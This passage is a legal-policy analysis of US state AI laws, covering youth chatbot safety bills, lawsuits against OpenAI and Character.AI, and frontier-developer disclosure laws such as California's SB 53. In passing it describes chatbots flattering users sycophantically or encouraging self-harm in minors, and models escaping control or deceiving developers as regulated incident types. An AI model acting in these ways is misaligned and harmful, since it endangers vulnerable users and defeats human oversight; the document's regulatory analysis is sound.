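Age checks are the clearest borrowing from social media law. The January version required companies to check ages using methods permitted under Article 45 of the state's business law, the SAFE for Kids Act on addictive feeds. Both laws ban a feature by default, except for users the company has found to be adults. Hochul presented the chatbot law as building on the earlier act, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Some of the same advocates were also involved. The Kids Code Coalition,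 from the campaign for design codes, urged legislators to act, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026).

The last column of this table lists similar rules in earlier online laws. Only the link to the SAFE for Kids Act appears in the bill's text, and the other similarities may be coincidental.

| | New York (2025) | California SB 243 (2025) | New York S9051 (2026) | Similar earlier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
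| Covered systems | Designed to simulate a relationship | Capable of meeting social needs | Generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses," with exceptions | None |
| Telling users it is AI | All users, every three hours | Users who might be misled; known minors, every three hours | No pretending to be human with minors | Colorado's repeated social media notices |
| Self-harm | Detect and refer | Publish a protocol, refer and report yearly | No encouraging self-harm in minors | Texas's duty to filter material that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" harm |
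| Users' ages | No rule | Extra duties if the company knows a user is a minor | Check ages before offering restricted features | New York's SAFE for Kids Act |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Private lawsuits; at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation | Private suits against pornography sites in Louisiana and Utah |

### Which court rulings did the drafters use?

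The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed *Moody v. NetChoice* in its July 2026 analysis of SB 1119, mainly to argue that the First Amendment may not protect chatbot output. In discussing the First Amendment, the committee didn't mention the Ninth Circuit's rulings on California's design code, which concerned duties much closer to those in SB 1119.

Those rulings may still have influenced the July version, which covered severe emotional harm "to a reasonable child." That wording addresses the Ninth Circuit's objection that a company might break the design code because of one child's reaction, although the phrase could also have come from the ballot measure. Industry groups still called the standard nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much in maturity and resilience.

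Other parts of the July version carried more legal risk. It limited the hours when a chatbot could send notifications to children, although a trial judge had blocked similar limits in SB 976, California's law on addictive feeds. It also required companies to assess how their chatbots might harm children. These assessments resemble the reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked, but the company would assess its own product, and the audit reports would go to the attorney general confidentially.

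The bill also banned "excessively sycophantic" responses, meaning flattery that keeps users engaged and is likely to impair their judgment. The committee says this wording came from the definition of dark patterns in California's privacy law. A group representing startups argued that the wording was too vague and might violate the First Amendment.

New York's bill names specific features, which courts have found easier to accept than a general duty to prevent harm. However, many of its "design features" are kinds of output. A ban on encouraging disordered eating, for example, depends on what the chatbot says, and an Arkansas judge applied strict scrutiny to a platform law for a similar reason. Like most bills, New York's cites no court rulings.

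### Why nobody has sued yet

Like Utah's first pornography law, SB 243 relies on private lawsuits, so a company that wants to block it has no obvious official to sue. The committee's analysis doesn't suggest that California's legislators chose private lawsuits for this reason. SB 1119 is easier to challenge in court because its July version let public prosecutors seek penalties.

Timing may be another reason. The Oregon and Washington laws and New York's second law take effect on January 1, 2027, and xAI sued over California's training data law only shortly before it took effect.

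The requirement to tell users they are talking to AI is also among the easier ones to defend in court, probably under the lenient Zauderer standard, because the notice states a fact about the product. SB 243 further requires companies to disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors." This disclosure is closer to the social media warnings that companies are challenging, though it makes no specific medical claim.

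### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida rejected the First Amendment defense in Garcia v. Character Technologies. The case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming a romantic relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. The judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let the case continue on the theory that the chatbot was a defective product. The parties have since settled, so no appeals court will decide the question in this case.

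The California committee's staff took a similar view. They reasoned that a conventional program delivers a message its programmer chose in advance, while a large language model generates an answer piece by piece from patterns it learned in data, so its developers can't fully predict what it will produce. The staff relied on Justice Barrett's doubts about automated choices in *Moody* and on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that the government may stop AI that is "operating on its own."

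The sources don't justify this much confidence. Barrett raised the question without answering it, and Sunstein also warns that restrictions on AI speech might violate people's rights. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh and his coauthors point out that people can carefully shape a model to express their own views. Users have rights too, and although the staff doubted that courts would extend children's right to information to machine-generated text, a teenager who asks a chatbot about an election may have as much interest in the answer as one who reads it on a website.

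If courts treat the output as speech, the details of each ban will matter. The staff argued that SB 1119 mostly covers content that would probably be illegal if a human adult said it to a child. That defense is harder to make for New York's January draft, which banned "outputs framed as personal opinions." Under that draft, a chatbot could not have told a 16-year-old which of two essays it thought was better.

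### Does Section 230 apply?

Section 230 covers only content that someone else provides, and anyone even partly responsible for creating content counts as a provider of it. When a company's own model generates a new reply to a suicidal teenager, the company will have trouble arguing that someone else provided it. The company has a better argument if the chatbot quotes a web page or plays a character that another user created.

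The committee's analysis doesn't discuss Section 230, and courts haven't settled whether the statute covers text that a chatbot generates. If it doesn't, states will have more room to regulate chatbots than social media. Section 230 preempted Texas's requirement that platforms filter harmful posts, but it might not preempt a similar requirement for chatbot replies.

### Suits under consumer protection law

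States can also sue chatbot companies under laws they already have. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of encouraging young people to commit crimes and violence. On September 28, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, arguing that OpenAI had admitted it couldn't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). He wants the court to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

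On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan writes that the states accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests and failing to protect minors. Arizona also says the company hid its use of dark patterns, such as making ChatGPT seem human to keep people using it. Arkansas added claims for negligence and defective design, and Montana relies partly on its privacy law.

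Suing under an existing consumer protection law avoids some of the problems that new statutes face. A trade association can't block a decades-old law just because a state applies it to a chatbot. The company has to defend itself in state court, perhaps before a local jury. The First Amendment also gives little protection to false advertising, and a claim about OpenAI's marketing doesn't require a court to decide whether ChatGPT's answers are speech. The claims about addictive design could still raise that question.

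### Do the suits replace legislation?

R Street argues that legislators should look first to existing consumer protection and civil rights laws. The October suits take that approach, but most of the states involved have not clearly chosen it over legislation. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had already passed chatbot laws, and their suits also cover matters outside those laws, including inaccurate medical advice and security failures during tests of OpenAI's models.

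A suit looks more like a substitute for legislation in Arizona, where the governor had vetoed a chatbot bill four months earlier. The same may be true of Florida, where legislators had reservations about Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed "AI Bill of Rights," which included chatbot rules. Florida was not among the eleven states with chatbot laws in June.

There is better evidence that legal action helps bring about statutes. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. California named SB 1119 after him, and Assemblymember Alex Bores cited his death before New York's vote. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies asking for safeguards, and the California committee later marked which of those safeguards SB 1119 would put into law.

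In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects Florida's suit to show other plaintiffs how to proceed and to point legislators to problems that need a statute. The October suits came too late to influence the 2026 laws. If OpenAI agrees to a detailed settlement, legislators in those states may see less need for a new law, while a defeat in court would give them a reason to write one.

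## Safety disclosure laws for frontier AI developers

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois require the largest of them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. No company appears to have sued over these laws. Governors and lobbyists had already removed much of what companies disliked, starting when California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

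### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have needed a safety protocol, a way to shut the model down, and yearly outside audits. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models and let regulators update the definition of a covered model.

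Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* attributes the veto to concerns about premature regulation. Newsom also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

He then asked a group of researchers for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came out that June and recommended an approach called "trust but verify." Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that, under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims.

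Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rebuilt another of his bills, SB 53, around the report, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). Legislators then weakened it. A California Assembly analysis lists the changes, which included:

- dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030
- raising the revenue test for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million
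- excluding models below the computing threshold
- replacing the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered with yearly recommendations to the legislature.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened California's AI safety bill. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

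### What SB 53 requires

The law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

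A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it tests for these risks, reduces them, secures its models and uses outside evaluators. The developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the state can fine it for breaking its framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The summary can go in a model card, a document that many developers already publish with new models.

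Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

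SB 53 also forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other workers keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) traces the narrow definition of covered employees to late amendments.

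### How New York and Illinois used the template

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That bill used the same thresholds as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, so the vetoed SB 1047 was probably its source.

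Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on the condition that legislators amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act adopts California's definition of covered models. The act kept New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but lowered the fines.

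Illinois passed SB 315 a few months later. DLA Piper (2026) describes its legislators as choosing between the two earlier laws on the few points where they differed. They took the penalties and the 72-hour deadline from New York and the whistleblower protections from California. They also added yearly audits, which California had dropped from SB 53 and New York had left out of the final RAISE Act.

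| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for large developers | Over $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
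| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

The Illinois auditors must be independent and have experience with frontier model safety, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The developer must publish a summary of their findings and a redacted copy of the report.

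California copied its definition of a frontier model from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the phrase "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations." President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but three state laws now use its threshold.

### Does the computing threshold still work?

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Under all three laws, a model below that threshold isn't a frontier model, however capable it is.

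Further training could in principle bring these models back under the laws. SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the first run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The total is 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. If the developer later uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve the same model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is covered.

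However, Claude's published figure already includes this later training, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish cited in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter noted that the statement covers "most" models, so the company's strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed the threshold.

If even one Claude model crosses the threshold, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and it easily passes the revenue test. But SB 53's framework, risk summaries and mandatory incident reports apply only to frontier models, and the state encourages reports about smaller ones without requiring them. The whistleblower rules, however, cover dangers from any of the developer's general-purpose models, so an employee who warned about a smaller Claude model could still be protected. A company whose models all stay below the threshold has no duties under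 SB 53, whatever its revenue.

This gap follows from the late amendment that excluded models below the threshold. In their findings, legislators warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, but they seem not to have expected that a leading company could advance the frontier with less computing power. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Those numbers may be too high, since Kaplan also wrote that outside estimates of the computing power used to train Claude have typically been too high.

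California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by January 1, 2027. It stopped taking public comments for this review on June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. That was six months before Anthropic's disclosure. Only the legislature can change the threshold, whereas SB 1047 would have let regulators do it. New York and Illinois would have to update their own versions of the definitions.

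A better measure is hard to find. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can check. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss as an alternative, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts. It would be simpler to apply the duties to every advanced model from a company that already qualifies as a large frontier developer.

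### Why has nobody sued?

The closest thing to a court challenge is a suit against the AI companies, which does not contest the state laws. AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) reported on the suit in November.

OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, while trade groups criticized it over liability, unclear standards and its effect on open-source work. A suit by a trade association would be awkward because some of the largest covered companies favor the law. But support can't account for every developer that hasn't sued over these laws. xAI challenged California's training data law just before it took effect on January 1, 2026, but appears not to have challenged SB 53, which took effect the same day and probably covers the company.

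The modest duties are a better explanation. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. This also helps explain why companies support the laws. A rule that matches what they already do costs them little and binds competitors that do less.

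Companies may also have been reluctant to sue because states can easily defend factual disclosure requirements. This is probably a smaller reason, because X challenged California's content reports and NetChoice challenged Colorado's health warnings, and both won rulings against the states.

A company that dislikes the state laws might prefer to have Congress override them all at once. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* described a bipartisan proposal from June 2026 that would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks and bar states from regulating AI model development for three years. xAI sued Colorado even though the hope of federal preemption could make a lawsuit seem unnecessary.

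It is also early, since the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027 and the Illinois audits start a year later. Companies that accept SB 53 may object more to publishing an auditor's criticism.

### How a compelled-speech challenge might go

A developer challenging California's SB 53 would have a clear defendant in the attorney general, the only official who can seek the law's penalties. It would probably argue that the required risk summaries force it to give opinions on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, which scientists dispute. The Ninth Circuit has applied strict scrutiny to two California laws that required companies to report on hate speech or on harms to children. A facial challenge might also be feasible, because every large frontier developer must publish a framework and summarize its assessments.

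California could answer that SB 53 leaves opinions to the developer, which picks its own thresholds and tests and then reports what it did and found. New York's law on hateful conduct became easier to defend for a similar reason, after the state's highest court held that platforms didn't have to use the state's definition. California's argument works well for test results but less well for a judgment that a model's remaining risk is acceptable, and SB 53 does impose its own definition of catastrophic risk.

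The state could also distinguish the two Ninth Circuit cases by their subject. The laws in those cases required companies to judge what people post or see online, while most of SB 53 concerns what a model might do, such as carry out a cyberattack. The exception is expert help with weapons, which a model might give just by answering a question.

If a court still applied strict scrutiny, California would be in a better position than Colorado was with its health warnings. Colorado could have warned children about social media through its own messages, but a state can't describe the risks of an unreleased model that only its developer has tested. The developer might reply that the state could test models itself or pay companies to volunteer their results, but testing would still require access to the models.

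An incident report under SB 53 gives the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it was connected with the internal use of a frontier model, so a court would probably treat it as factual. The whistleblower rules regulate employers and don't compel speech. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk could be more vulnerable because it isn't limited to advertising and might cover an executive's newspaper article, although it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets, which would weaken a property claim like the one xAI made against the training data law. If a court blocked one provision, a severability clause would help the others survive.

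The pending appeal in *xAI v. Bonta* could show how the Ninth Circuit treats factual disclosures by AI developers. California may have a stricter law to defend by the time the court rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposed state-set safety standards, mandatory independent testing, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If legislators adopt these proposals, developers will have more reason to sue because they will lose much more by complying than they do under SB 53.
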